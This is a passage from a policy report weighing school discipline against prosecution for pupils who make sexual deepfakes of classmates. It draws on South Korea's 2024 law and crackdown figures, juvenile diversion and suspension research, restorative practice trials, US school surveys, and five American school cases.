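Both experiments also had advantages that schools lack. Random testing made detection nearly certain, but no comparable test exists for a fake image on a pupil's phone. The participants were adults under a court order, who faced a possible prison sentence beyond the few days in jail. HOPE is therefore closer to Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid than to a school acting alone.

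### South Korea's 2024 law

South Korea comes closest to a national test of criminal law against sexual deepfakes. Until 2024, its law punished makers only if they intended to distribute the result. Gong (2024) reported in *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes* that police made arrests in 48% of 2023 cases involving fake sexual material, a much lower rate than for other digital sex crimes. About half of those who went to trial received suspended sentences, according to an analysis by the broadcaster MBC.

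In August 2024, journalists and volunteers exposed many Telegram chat rooms, some with thousands of members, where people shared deepfakes of women they knew. Many victims and suspects were school pupils. Kim's *Shades of Deepfake, Digital Sex Crimes and Minor Protection* dates the first legislative response to 26 September, about five weeks after the story broke. The revised law took effect in October.

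South Korea's revised law removed the need to prove an intention to distribute, according to *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes* (Moon, 2025). Unlike the Take It Down Act, it also covers the audience. Anyone who possesses, buys, stores or views a sexual deepfake can receive up to three years in prison or a fine of 30 million won, about $22,200, according to *Cabinet approves bill revision to punish possessing, watching deepfake porn* (2024). In November 2024 the National Assembly voted 272 out of 273 to let police also work undercover in cases with adult victims, *Undercover probes of digital sex crimes permitted* (2024) reports.

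### Two years of crackdowns

The police then ran year-long campaigns against what they call cyber sexual violence, a category that includes sexual deepfakes, child sexual abuse material and secret filming. Financial News' *Police Conduct Intensive Crackdown on Digital Sexual Violence* (2025) reports the results to October 2025, and The Korea Herald gives the share of teenagers among deepfake suspects. A Korean newspaper report by 김 (2026), *아동 성착취물 2000개가 PC 안에…경찰, 사이버성폭력 사범 3430명 무더기 검거*, gives the police figures for the following year.

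| | Nov 2024 to Oct 2025 | 17 Nov 2025 to Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Offences recorded, all types | 4,413 | 4,411 |
| Offences solved | 3,411 (77%) | 3,267 (74%) |
| People arrested | 3,557 | 3,430 |
| People held in custody | 221 | 148 |
| Teenagers among all suspects | 47.6% | 44% |
| "False video" offences recorded | 1,553 | 1,168 |
| Teenagers among deepfake suspects | 61.8% | 59% |

An arrest here generally means that police identified and booked a suspect. They held only about 6% of suspects in custody in the first year and 4% in the second.

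Newspapers have used different figures for deepfakes in the first year. The figure of 1,553 covers recorded offences under the law on false videos, the main deepfake offence. Police also count child sexual abuse material made with deepfake tools, which brings the total to 1,827. They solved 1,462 of those cases (80%) and arrested 1,438 people. The Korea Herald says that deepfakes of children were counted under both headings. However, the four categories of offence add up to exactly the overall total of 4,413, so that total seems to include each case only once.

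The second year's 1,168 should therefore be compared with 1,553, a fall of 25%, or about 21% per day because the second campaign was 16 days shorter. The police prefer to compare 1,603 cases in January to October 2025 with 1,176 in the same months of 2026, a fall of 26%. The 2026 months lie entirely within the second campaign, yet their total is higher than the campaign's 1,168, so the two series must define a case differently, though both show a drop of roughly a quarter.

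### Whether the law caused the fall

The police credit tougher penalties and the government's wider response. Their arrest totals are weak evidence for this, since arrests measure enforcement. Arrests for all cyber sexual violence rose by 48% in the first campaign, from 2,406 to 3,557. According to The Korea Herald, officials attributed the rise partly to cheaper AI tools and partly to the new law, which created more offences. Neither this rise nor the slight drop in arrests a year later shows whether the law worked.

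The fall in recorded deepfake offences is better evidence. The same law applied throughout both campaigns. Police opened more than three times as many undercover operations, which should have brought more cases to light. Nothing suggests that fake images became harder to make. As a rough comparison, recorded cases of secret filming rose by 30%, from 857 to 1,115, so people had not stopped reporting sexual offences.

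But the scandal itself may explain part of the pattern. Reports to police of fake sexual material rose from 180 in 2023 to 964 in 2024, according to *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제* (백 and 박, 2025), a study for a women's and family foundation in the province around Seoul. During the scandal many women searched for fakes of themselves, and some found fakes they would otherwise never have known about. As public attention faded, fewer victims may have looked, which would reduce reports of deepfakes more than reports of secret filming. Some offenders may also have moved to channels that police cannot see. There is no similar country without such a law to compare with.

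The number of victims who seek help is a measure that does not depend on arrests. Jung (2026), in *Digital sex crimes against minors in Korea rise nearly 30-fold*, reports that 3,052 people aged 19 or under sought help from Korea's national support centre in 2025, up from 111 in 2018. The figure covers all digital sex crimes, and more victims will seek help as the centre becomes better known. Still, the number reached a record in 2025, the first full year of the new law.

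Even if the law and the crackdowns did reduce offending, the Korean figures cannot show whether longer sentences or a higher chance of being caught was responsible, because both increased at the same time. Police made arrests in 48% of fake-image cases in 2023 and solved 80% of deepfake cases in the first campaign, although the two figures may not cover the same offences. On Nagin's account, the higher chance of being caught probably did more.

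Korea is also a poor example of rare prosecution, at least once a case is on record, but the number of unrecorded cases is unknown. Suppose police learn of one offence in ten and solve 80% of those. An offender's chance of arrest is then 8%. If the chance of conviction were also 8%, the sentence needed to match the school's suspension in the worked example would fall from the equivalent of 240 days' suspension to about 60. A country that invests heavily in policing can therefore narrow the gap in deterrence between court and school considerably.

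Evidence held abroad limits what police can do. Foreign messaging services and platforms answered about 58% of the 26,697 data requests that Korean police sent them, according to The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace*. South Korea has not joined the Budapest Convention, which helped American and French authorities share evidence in the case of the seized websites. Police can still catch many people by finding one seller. They arrested a man in his twenties who had advertised made-to-order fakes based on photographs of acquaintances, and then 112 men who had sent him pictures and bought the fakes.

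### Mild penalties from school committees

Korean pupils already faced local punishment while deepfakes were spreading. School violence committees handled 629 deepfake cases between 2022 and August 2024, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't claims aside, students receive slaps on wrist for deepfake porn* (2024). Police received about 640 reports of deepfake offences by people of all ages between 2022 and July 2024. These cases overlap, and the committees may have counted punishments rather than incidents, but pupils were probably at least as likely to be punished by a school committee as by the police.

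The committees' penalties were light. In 347 cases, or 55%, the penalty left no mark on the pupil's record. Only 99 cases ended in a change of class, a forced transfer or expulsion, and the committees expelled two offenders. Jeon Su-min, a lawyer, said committees tended to see no point in moving an offender whose victim was already in a different class. They also treated deepfakes as violence that did not happen face to face.

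Deepfakes of pupils multiplied during this period, which seems to count against the view that likely but mild punishment deters. Supporters of local control can reply that most offenders may never have come before a committee, and that a penalty with no lasting consequence is a poor test of the idea. Both replies are reasonable, but they imply that schools are more likely than prosecutors to punish offenders only if pupils report one another, and that school sanctions deter only if they matter to the offender.

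Since the law changed, pupils can face school discipline and criminal prosecution at once. In July 2026, police in South Chungcheong province referred a high school student to prosecutors on suspicion of making and distributing sexual deepfakes of three classmates in May. The school's committee had reportedly ordered him to transfer to another school, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Teenager Referred to Prosecutors for Producing and Distributing Deepfake Sexual Crime Content* (2026). The police took about two months to search his phone and pass on the file. A conviction would take longer, but an investigation this prompt already brings some of the informal consequences that Nagin describes.

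### Whether teenagers know it is a crime

A criminal penalty can deter only people who know about it. The Asia Business Daily's *Government Strengthens Sentences for Deepfake Sexual Exploitation Materials... Punishment Even for Possession* reports that when the Korean cabinet approved the law, Prime Minister Han Duck-soo said many offenders were teenagers who lacked awareness of the crime. Nearly two years later, Cho Seung-no, who leads a cybercrime team in the Seoul police, told a forum that many young suspects still said they had not realised it was a serious offence, though suspects have an obvious reason to say so.

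Surveys of pupils in general suggest that ignorance is less common. The Korean education ministry published a survey of pupils in December 2024, after the scandal and the new law. 백 and 박 conclude from it that pupils understand well that digital sex crimes are illegal and how much victims suffer. In an earlier survey of 944 pupils in Daegu (박, 2023, *아동·청소년의 디지털 성범죄 인식 및 실태*), 95.1% considered digital sex crime serious, including 92.3% of boys, though a pupil can think something serious without knowing that it is a crime. Most under-18s in the American survey that Stanford HAI cites did know the law.

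Cho could still be right despite these results. In a school of 1,000 pupils, half of them boys, about 40 boys would not see the harm if the figure is 8%, and offenders may come disproportionately from this group. Lessons about the law could still reach them. Such lessons would do little for a boy who knows the law and expects to get away with it, and the young men in Hjalmarsson's study did not change their behaviour even when they thought jail had become more likely.

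In the ministry's survey, 79.8% of pupils chose quick and certain punishment as a way to prevent sexual deepfakes, second only to education at 85.5%. Schools are well placed to provide both. A school could tell pupils at assembly, without naming anyone, that it dealt with, for example, four cases last term, and how soon after the first report it did so. This would give pupils a reason to expect that they would be caught, while telling them that the maximum sentence is three years would mostly repeat what they already know.

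## What school discipline and prosecution do to young offenders

Some boys will make a fake nude despite the threat of punishment and get caught. How a school or court responds can affect whether they harm anyone again and whether they finish school. Supporters of local control think a school can reform such a boy while harming him less than a court would. Sceptics reply that school discipline only looks gentler because it involves no judge or criminal record, and that a suspension may still do lasting damage. Researchers have tested both claims, mostly by studying young people who stole, fought or disrupted lessons.

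### Trials of the juvenile court

Formal processing means taking young offenders through the juvenile court instead of warning, diverting or releasing them. Diversion keeps a case out of court, with or without a programme such as counselling. Formal processing might frighten young offenders into behaving or get them into treatment. It might also label them delinquents, so that police watch them more closely, teachers expect less of them and they spend more time with other offenders.

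Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and Guckenburg (2013), in *Formal System Processing of Juveniles*, pooled 29 experiments, published between 1973 and 2008, in which researchers randomly assigned a total of 7,304 juveniles to formal processing or diversion before any court had found them guilty. The table gives the standardised difference between the two groups, which is the difference divided by how widely individuals vary. A negative number means the processed group did worse.

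| Outcome | Experiments | Effect of formal processing | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who offended again, first follow-up | 27 | −0.11 | −0.22 to 0.02 |
| Share who offended again, longest follow-up | 27 | −0.15 | −0.265 to −0.035 |
| Number of offences | 7 | −0.23 | −0.41 to −0.06 |
| Severity of offences | 9 | −0.14 | −0.33 to 0.05 |
| Offences that young people reported themselves | 5 | −0.15 | −0.40 to 0.10 |

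The first figure means about five or six more reoffenders for every hundred young people processed. Three of the five intervals include zero, so on those measures court may have made no difference. But none of the averages favours court, and court cost more in nearly every comparison.

Court did slightly worse than simply releasing the young person, with an effect of −0.04 on the share who offended again, and worse still than diversion with some kind of service, where the effect was −0.16. On this evidence, a school that drops a case prevents reoffending about as well as a court, and a school that provides a useful service does better.

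Around three-quarters of the experiments date from before 1990, and they concern minor offences such as small thefts and disorder. Petrosino and colleagues also warn of "net-widening", in which a diversion programme takes in children the authorities would otherwise have left alone. A law that required schools to open a formal case on every pupil who forwarded an image could have this effect.

### Newer evidence on diversion

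*Crossroads in juvenile justice* (Cauffman, Beardslee and colleagues, 2020) followed 1,216 boys aged 13 to 17 for five years after a first arrest in California, Louisiana or Pennsylvania for somewhat more serious offences, such as assault and theft. The study used charges that had led to formal processing in 35 to 65% of past cases, so that some boys would be formally processed and similar boys would not. Of the 1,216 boys, 547 went before a judge, and the other 669 typically got a few months of probation with conditions such as an apology letter, an anger management class or community service.

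About 60% of the boys who went before a judge were arrested again within five years, compared with 43% of those who did not. About 28% spent time locked up, compared with 17% of the others, and 71% finished high school, compared with 78%. The researchers did not assign boys at random, but they adjusted for 33 differences in background. If going to court caused the entire gap in re-arrests, sending six boys to court leads to about one more boy being arrested again.

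Part of that gap may reflect closer policing. The two groups reported about the same range of offences overall, which suggests that police caught the processed boys more often for similar conduct. But the processed boys reported more violence, so closer policing is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Two reviews for the Youth Endowment Fund, an English charity, examined schemes that divert children from court. Mallion, Hedges and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Approaches to Pre-Court Diversion*, combined 35 studies of schemes with official conditions, such as youth cautions, and found 14% less reoffending than under the usual treatment. Ten of the studies were randomised trials. The three British ones showed only a small effect that could have been chance. Keenan, Hedges and colleagues (2025), in *Informal approaches to Pre-court diversion*, found 30% less reoffending in nine studies of schemes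 without formal sanctions, but they have low confidence in the figure. If 40 of every 100 processed children reoffended, these estimates would mean about 34 after formal diversion and 28 after informal diversion. Informal diversion worked best for first contacts with the police and minor offences, and police tend to choose it for children who already pose little risk.

Going to court does not always make children more likely to reoffend, at least when the sentence is constructive. A UK government analysis compared children whom police had only cautioned with similar children given referral orders, a court sentence in which a panel agrees a programme with the child. The two groups reoffended at similar rates in all three cohorts.

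Adding a programme does not always help. *Re-Frame Efficacy Trial Report* (Coulton, Hendrie and Gannon, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 364 children whom police had caught with drugs such as cannabis and chosen to divert. Half got two sessions with a drugs worker, and the others got a single conversation with advice. Six months later, the children who got two sessions had offended slightly more (a standardised difference of 0.18, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.36), though this could be due to chance. WithYou, the charity that ran the programme, suggests in *The diversion is the intervention* (2026) that avoiding a criminal record and talking to a sympathetic adult may account for most of the benefit. The trial cannot confirm this explanation, because police diverted every child in it. Still, a school should not assume that a short course on image abuse will add much to a serious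 first conversation.

### How a school can be harsher than a court

Handling a case in school instead of court changes who decides the penalty, and may make it heavier. A boy whom prosecutors divert from court may write an apology and stay in his class, while a boy whose school expels him loses his class, his friends and perhaps months of lessons. American public schools can suspend a pupil for up to ten days after little more than telling him the accusation and hearing his side.

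The best evidence on harsh schools comes from Charlotte-Mecklenburg, a school district in North Carolina. In the summer of 2002 it redrew its school boundaries after a court ended busing for racial integration, and about half of all pupils changed schools. Children from the same neighbourhood and the same old school could be sent to new schools that differed greatly in how much they suspended pupils. *The School-to-Prison Pipeline* (Bacher-Hicks, Billings and Deming, 2024) uses this change to compare otherwise similar children. It measures each school's strictness by the number of days it had suspended pupils in earlier years, adjusted for differences in the pupils it took.

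*Proving the School-to-Prison Pipeline*, published in Education Next, followed 26,246 middle-school pupils into adulthood. It found that attending a school one standard deviation stricter than average raised the chance of arrest between ages 16 and 21 by 3.2 percentage points (17%), the chance of going to jail by 2.5 points (20%), and the chance of dropping out of high school by 1.7 points. The extra crimes involved drugs, fraud, arson and burglary, while serious violent crime did not rise.

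These effects are averages for all pupils, including those who were never suspended. In a middle school of 600 pupils, 3.2 points is about 19 more young people arrested. By the Crossroads study's estimate, prosecutors would have to send more than 100 boys to court instead of diverting them to produce the same increase. The comparison is rough because the two studies measure different things in different populations, but it shows how a moderately harsh routine applied to everybody can do more total damage than a severe procedure applied to a few.

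The Charlotte study cannot show that suspending one boy for one serious act makes him a criminal. It measured a school's general strictness, and strict schools may also differ in other ways, although two other differences tested, teacher turnover and test-score gains, did not predict later crime. White boys in stricter schools scored slightly higher in maths and reading, probably because disruptive classmates were absent more often, but they were also 4.9 percentage points more likely to be arrested later.

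Strictness depended largely on the principal, and suspensions rose at a school when a strict principal arrived. When the district later required the superintendent's approval to suspend children in their first three years of school, these suspensions fell by 90% within a year. Districts could require similar approval for long exclusions over sexual deepfakes while still letting schools separate the pupils immediately.

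### Zero tolerance and unequal suspension

Zero-tolerance rules set fixed and usually severe penalties regardless of the circumstances. *Are Zero Tolerance Policies Effective in the Schools?*, a review by an American Psychological Association task force, found surprisingly little evidence in their favour after twenty years of use. Schools with more suspensions tended to have a worse climate and lower results, even after researchers allowed for pupils' backgrounds, and suspended pupils tended to misbehave more later. Most of this evidence is correlational, and difficult schools may need to suspend more. The Charlotte study partly answers that objection because its pupils did not choose their new schools.

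Schools also suspend some groups of pupils at higher rates than others. According to the US Department of Education, Black children made up about 15% of public school pupils in 2017–18 but 38% of those suspended out of school, which made them about three and a half times as likely to be suspended as other pupils. Pupils with disabilities made up about 13% of enrolment and a quarter of suspensions, roughly twice the rate of other pupils.

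Unequal discipline rates do not prove that pupils are punished differently for the same act. In *Disparities and Discrimination in Student Discipline by Race and Family Income* (2021), Nathan Barrett and colleagues studied fights in Louisiana between one Black and one white pupil, and found that the Black pupils were suspended for about a twentieth of a day longer. This suggests that most of the gap has other sources, such as which schools children attend and which incidents staff choose to write up. The task force noted that Black pupils were often punished for more subjective offences, such as disrespect.

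Unequal suspension counts against local control on the fifth measure, side effects, but the justice system is unequal too. Youth Endowment Fund's *Support, not prosecution, cuts child reoffending, global review finds* describes an analysis of nearly 265,000 children and young people in London. Police diverted 50.7% of Black children and 59.5% of white children, and the gap remained after the researchers allowed for the offence and earlier arrests. Sending cases to the police would therefore still expose children to unequal treatment, with penalties that last longer.

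An accusation about a sexual deepfake leaves less room for subjective judgement than an accusation of disrespect, because staff can look for an image. Bias could still enter when they decide whether a boy who forwarded it is a culprit or a witness, and how to punish a victim who hits back. A fixed penalty would also make no allowance for a disabled pupil who may not have understood what he was sending.

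### Police stationed in schools

Many American schools have their own police officer, which makes discipline harder to separate from prosecution. In *The Thin Blue Line in Schools* (2023), Lucy Sorensen and colleagues used national data from 2014 to 2018 to compare schools whose local police agencies narrowly won federal money for officers with schools whose agencies narrowly missed out. Officers reduced some kinds of violence, such as fights, but did not prevent shootings or other incidents with guns.

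Officers also increased suspensions, expulsions, referrals to police and arrests, and the increases were more than twice as large for Black pupils as for white pupils. More pupils missed a lot of school, particularly those with disabilities. *Patrolling Public Schools* (2019), Emily Weisburst's earlier study of Texas, found that federal grants for school police raised discipline rates in middle schools by 6%, mostly through penalties for minor misconduct. Receiving a grant for three years was associated with a 2.5% fall in high school graduation.

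Officers do make schools safer, and a pupil who is regularly beaten up may well think this worth the harm they cause. But the gain comes mostly from deterring conduct that an officer can see in a corridor, so schools that rely on an officer to deal with sexual deepfakes may get the additional arrests with little of the additional safety. An officer can see the fights that follow a deepfake, however. According to The Hechinger Report's *When typical middle school antics mean suspensions, handcuffs or jail*, middle school is when children are most at risk of arrest for assaults that injure nobody, and the girl in Lafourche Parish was that age.

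### Restorative practice

Restorative practice brings the offender, the victim and others together in a structured meeting to discuss the harm and agree how to repair it. Whole-school versions add regular discussion circles so that pupils and staff know one another before anything goes wrong. The idea is popular, but the evidence for it is thin. *Use of Restorative Justice and Restorative Practices at School*, a systematic review, found 34 studies, of which only six were randomised trials.

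The largest American trial ran in Pittsburgh from 2015 to 2017. *Can Restorative Practices Improve School Climate and Curb Suspensions?* (Augustine, Engberg and colleagues, 2018) compared 22 schools whose staff received training with 22 that carried on as usual. In the trained schools, pupils lost fewer days to suspension, the gap between Black and white pupils narrowed, and teachers thought their schools had become safer.

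Other results were unfavourable to the programme. Suspensions did not fall in grades 6 to 8 (roughly ages 11 to 14), for boys, or for violent incidents, and arrests did not fall either. Academic results got worse in the middle grades, and Chalkbeat's *Major new study finds restorative justice led to safer schools* reports that the decline was in Black pupils' test scores. The Fordham Institute's *The effects of Pittsburgh's new restorative justice program* reports that teachers were unsure whether the meetings were meant to replace other penalties. The fall in suspensions may also partly reflect a change in staff behaviour.

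In 2019, Joie Acosta and colleagues published a two-year randomised trial of restorative practice in 13 Maine middle schools with more than 2,700 pupils. The schools assigned to restorative practice did no better than the others on school climate, social skills or bullying. Pupils who said they had experienced restorative practices reported a better climate and less cyberbullying, but happier pupils may be more likely to notice these practices. The trained schools may not have delivered much of the programme, in which case the trial tested the training more than the practice.

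Chicago had better results. In *From Retributive to Restorative*, Adukia, Feigenberg and Momeni (2025) followed the city's high schools as they adopted restorative practices at different times. Pupils' arrests fell by 19% overall, 35% at school and 15% outside it, according to UIC Today's *Restorative practices in schools reduce arrests, suspensions*. The fall outside school matters most. Staff can cut arrests at school by not calling the police, but they do not control arrests elsewhere, so pupils' behaviour probably changed. Average test scores did not fall. However, schools did not adopt the programme at random, and Chicago's older pupils may have been better able to take part in the meetings than Pittsburgh's middle-grade pupils.

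In England, the INCLUSIVE trial tested restorative practice against bullying and aggression in 40 secondary schools. *Broader impacts of an intervention to transform school environments* reports that researchers surveyed pupils at ages 11 to 12 and again two and three years later. The main results, published in 2018, showed a small fall in bullying and no clear change in aggression. Together, the studies suggest that restorative practice can replace some suspensions without making schools less safe, but they do not show that it reliably reforms the pupils who cause the most harm.

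### Preventing bullying

Schools can also try to reduce bullying by changing how bystanders respond. KiVa, a Finnish anti-bullying programme, uses lessons and computer games to teach pupils that bullies depend on bystanders' approval, and trains a team of staff to handle individual cases. A 2011 trial by Antti Kärnä and colleagues covered 8,237 pupils aged 10 to 12 in 78 schools, half of them randomly assigned to use KiVa. After nine months, pupils in KiVa schools reported less bullying and victimisation than pupils in the other schools, and classmates' reports also showed less victimisation. Results among older pupils were weaker and less consistent.

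Hannah Gaffney, Maria Ttofi and David Farrington (2019) combined 100 evaluations and found that school anti-bullying programmes reduced bullying by about 19 to 20% and victimisation by 15 to 16%. A companion review of 24 evaluations found that programmes reduced cyberbullying by roughly 10 to 15%. These reductions compare well with the results of any penalty in this section, and the programmes help students before anyone has hurt them.

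A 2015 review by David Yeager and colleagues of trials covering several year groups found that anti-bullying programmes worked up to about age 13, after which the average effect fell to zero. Older teenagers may resent adults telling them how to treat one another. In the cases that reach lawyers, the makers of fake nudes are mostly 14 to 16, so starting a programme at that age is probably too late.

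### From fights and theft to sexual deepfakes

No trial compares ways of responding to pupils who make sexual deepfakes, so every finding here applies only by analogy. The research on courts applies best to a 14-year-old boy with no record who made a few images. He resembles the first offenders in the Crossroads study, and prosecution could damage his schooling and expectations in the same way. But his offence differs in seriousness, since hardly any of the trials involved sexual offences.

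Michael Caldwell (2016) pooled 106 sets of data on more than 33,000 young sexual offenders and found that about 5% were caught for another sexual offence over roughly five years. In the more recent data, the figure was under 3%. If makers of deepfakes are similar, courts have little sexual reoffending to prevent. But they may differ, because a boy can make another image in minutes with a small chance of being caught. Prosecution for a sexual offence can also bring a harsher label than prosecution for theft. Elizabeth Letourneau and colleagues found that putting young offenders on South Carolina's sex-offender register did not reduce their reoffending.

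The findings on suspension apply less well to AI misuse. Suspending a truant gives him what he wanted, and suspending a boy for rudeness protects no particular person. Removing a boy who made a fake nude of a classmate may be the only way she can attend class without him, so a short exclusion has a purpose that the Charlotte figures do not measure. The figures are still relevant to how long the exclusion lasts and what happens to him during it, because he gains nothing from the lessons he misses. Moving him to another class or school can protect her with less harm to his education.

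Restorative meetings are the hardest option to judge because the victim is expected to take part. Two boys who fought can often apologise to each other sincerely, but a girl whose classmate made a fake nude of her may not want to be in a room with him, and an apology does not remove copies from other pupils' phones. The nearest evidence is Kathleen Daly's 2006 study of almost 400 cases in South Australia in which young people were accused of sexual offences. Only about half of the cases that went to court ended with proof of a sexual offence, whereas a young person had to admit the offence before a restorative conference could take place. Daly concluded that conferences may be less harmful to victims than court. However, young people who admit an offence differ from those who contest it, so some of the advantage may come from which cases were sent to conferences.

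Most of the other research measured outcomes for offenders. *Evidence Pack Targeted Prevention and Diversion* (2026), from the Youth Justice Board for England and Wales, reports that little is known about whether victims feel safer after diversion, or about what happens when they decline to take part. A school can therefore be fairly confident that keeping a first offender out of court will not make him more dangerous, but much less confident that the girl he targeted will feel able to come back to class.

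## How schools have handled sexual deepfakes of pupils

Surveys, one interview study and a few press cases show how American schools have treated both the pupils who make fake nudes and the girls in the pictures. All this evidence is descriptive, so it can show that a school waited five days to call the police, but not what would have happened if it had called immediately or not at all.

### How common the images are

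The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American civil liberties organisation, has run the main surveys. In the summer of 2024 it questioned 1,316 high school pupils, 1,006 teachers and 1,028 parents (Center for Democracy & Technology, 2024). *In Deep Trouble* (Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel, 2024) reported from this survey that 15% of pupils knew of a sexual deepfake of somebody connected with their school. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) reported 12% for the same question in the 2024–25 school year. The share also fell among teachers, from 11% to 8%, but rose among parents, from 7% to 10%.

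A three-point change in samples of this size is only just larger than chance would normally produce. The rise among parents may mean they are catching up with what their children already knew. Real intimate pictures are still the bigger problem, since 26% of pupils had heard of one shared without consent in 2024–25.

Few surveys cover who makes the images. In one by Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit, 2% of 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 said they had created deepfake images (Education Week, 2025). Thorn found that 74% of those who had created them had targeted women, but that figure is only a rough guide because it is based on about two dozen people.

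Taken at face value, Thorn's 2% would mean that 20 pupils in a school of 1,000 had made a sexual deepfake. Yet about seven in eight pupils in CDT's second survey had heard of none at their school that year. Thorn's figure covers any time in a person's life, which explains part of the gap. The rest is probably because many makers keep the images to themselves or show them only to a few friends. If so, schools and police deal only with the images that spread.

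The American figures stop in the summer of 2025. In the more recent English poll published by Schools Week, 23% of secondary teachers knew of a pupil who had made a sexual image of another, and 19% said classmates had received it. Three per cent of primary teachers knew of a case.

### What schools tell staff and pupils

CDT asked in both years what schools had told teachers and pupils about sexual deepfakes. Every figure in the table fell.

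| | 2024 survey | 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers trained on how the discipline policy applies | 16% | 10% |
| Teachers trained on whom to tell within the school | 13% | 10% |
| Teachers trained on protecting the victim's privacy | 16% | 9% |
| Pupils whose school explained what a sexual deepfake is | 19% | 11% |
| Pupils whose school made the punishment clear | 20% | 15% |
| Pupils whose school explained whom to tell | 15% | 11% |

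The share of teachers whose school offered victims at least one kind of help, such as support in reporting an image or getting it taken down, rose by at least ten points to 27%. In 2024, only 5% said their school helped get images taken down.

Schools seem to prepare for sexual deepfakes only after an incident. In the 2024 survey, 54% of teachers who knew of a sexual deepfake at their school had received a policy on the subject, compared with 25% of other teachers. Some of that difference may arise because schools with clear policies hear about more cases.

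Some schools deliberately avoid telling pupils about nudify apps. Riana Pfefferkorn, a co-author of the Stanford study, told The Philadelphia Inquirer for *Radnor and Council Rock students made AI deepfakes of classmates* (2026) that children who learn about the apps might "make a beeline" for them. She thought recent publicity about AI-made sexual images had weakened this argument for silence, because pupils probably know about the apps anyway.

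In September 2024, Education Week (2024) surveyed about 1,100 educators, and more than half were concerned that pupils would make deepfakes of classmates or staff. Two years later, *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared* (Banerji, 2026) reported on a new survey by the same research centre, which found that many educators still did not know much about the risk.

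Besides late reporting to the authorities, Stanford HAI found that teachers generally had no training for sexual deepfake incidents and schools tended to have no crisis plan. Some schools were slow to act on a tip, and some focused more on disciplining the maker than on supporting the victim. Poor responses worsened the girls' trauma and made other families lose trust in the school.

However, the 52 people interviewed included only one teacher and no school leaders, though the researchers tried to recruit some. Almost half worked for nonprofits, online platforms or training companies. The researchers also obtained documents from four districts about incidents at five schools, but they had found those schools through news reports. The study is therefore good evidence that these failures happen, but it gives only a weak indication of how often they do.

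### How schools punish the makers

In the 2025 survey, 59% of teachers who knew of a case said that the pupil who shared the image was suspended for three days or more, expelled or reported to the police. None said that the school did nothing. The most common single response was counselling, at 39%, while 32% mentioned a long suspension, 24% the police and 15% expulsion.

Only 37 teachers answered this question, so the margin of error around the 59% is about 16 points. The figure in 2024 was 71%, but the drop could easily be due to chance. These teachers also knew only about pupils the school had caught, and in 2024, 34% of pupils agreed that their school was good at catching those who share sexual deepfakes.

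The surveys suggest that schools punish offenders when they have identified them and have proof, which is evidence against the idea that schools routinely protect them. They also suggest that police involvement is more common than criminal charges. A quarter of the teachers mentioned a report to the police, whereas the Stanford researchers found that charges against minors appear to be rare.

In a 2025 survey, 80% of pupils said criminal penalties would stop others from sharing such images, 77% said expulsion would, and 75% said telling the offender's parents would. A school can tell parents the same day at no cost. Only 45% thought a suspension of one or two days would work. These are guesses about other people's behaviour, but they support the earlier point that a penalty has to matter to the offender, and they suggest that a phone call home may matter more than a short suspension.

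### Five cases

The best-documented cases involve four state schools and one private one, Lancaster Country Day.

| School | When staff learned | When police learned | What the school did about the makers | Criminal case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beverly Vista Middle School, California | February 2024 | The same month | Expelled five boys | Outcome not public |
| Lancaster Country Day School, Pennsylvania | November 2023 | Mid-2024 | Did not report the first tip | Two boys received probation in 2026 |
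| Newtown Middle School, Council Rock district, Pennsylvania | 14 March 2025 | Five days later | Transferred two boys after their court cases | Juvenile court found both delinquent |
| Sixth Ward Middle School, Louisiana | 26 August 2025 | The same day | No discipline publicly known | Sheriff's department charged two boys |
| Radnor High School, Pennsylvania | 3 December 2025 | The same day | Not public | Police charged one boy with harassment |

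### Beverly Vista: expulsion within weeks

Five eighth-grade boys at Beverly Vista, a school in Beverly Hills, made and shared fake nudes of 16 girls in their grade, according to a news article held by the Minnesota Legislative Reference Library (2025). Administrators contacted the police after learning of the images. About two weeks later, the school board approved the boys' expulsions, which the families did not contest.

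This case is the strongest example of a school acting on its own authority. The girls did not have to wait for a court before the boys left their school. The school could act quickly because it knew who was responsible and the families accepted the penalty. If the boys had denied everything, the district would have had to prove its case at a hearing. Expulsion also moved five boys aged 13 or 14 into other schools, and the Charlotte findings on strict discipline are a reason to worry about how they did there. No public information shows whether the boys offended again or how the girls did afterwards.

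### Lancaster and Council Rock: schools that waited

At Lancaster Country Day, someone sent an anonymous tip in November 2023 through a hotline run by the state attorney general's office, but the head of the school did not pass it to the police. Parents learned the following May that the images existed and had been posted in a chat room, according to a police affidavit quoted by Fortune (2024). One mother told the news agency AFP that her 14-year-old daughter came to her "hysterically crying" after finding fake nudes of herself in circulation (Fortune, 2025).

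The two boys mentioned earlier admitted making about 350 images of at least 59 girls. Prosecutors charged them in December 2024, 13 months after the tip, and they received probation more than two years after the tip. The head of the school and the president of its board had left by then. Prosecutors did not charge the school because they concluded that state law did not clearly require staff to report AI images of this kind. Pennsylvania's senate voted unanimously in November 2025 to close that gap, but the bill was still before the House three months later.

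The delay in Lancaster probably did more damage than whether the school or the courts handled the case. If the first tip came early, either a school inquiry or a police search could have found the boys while there were fewer images and victims.

In Council Rock, a district north of Philadelphia, boys told the principal about the images on a Friday. Parents told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he met the accused boy and the boy's father but did not call the police until the middle of the next week. On the Monday after the boys' report, a girl told her mother, who called the school. The mother said the principal told her he had a list of parents to contact and had not got to it. The district says the police began investigating promptly once it notified them, but it declined to discuss the exact timing.

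The principal first brought in the parents, as supporters of local control would recommend. But the meeting also warned the boy, and victims' parents fear that it gave him several days to delete evidence. Police later obtained images from Snapchat with a subpoena, which no school can issue, and discovered 11 victims and a second boy whom the school had not identified.

The girls then started at the same high school as both boys. The district transferred the boys only after their court cases ended, and the parents' lawyer, Faranda-Diedrich, says the transfer took formal demand letters. A school can separate pupils without a conviction, so the district chose to wait.

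### Radnor and Sixth Ward: schools that found nothing

Radnor's administrators acted faster. On the evening of 2 December, five girls heard that a classmate had made sexual videos of them, and their parents emailed the school the next morning. The district says it contacted the police and child welfare officials on the day it spoke to the families.

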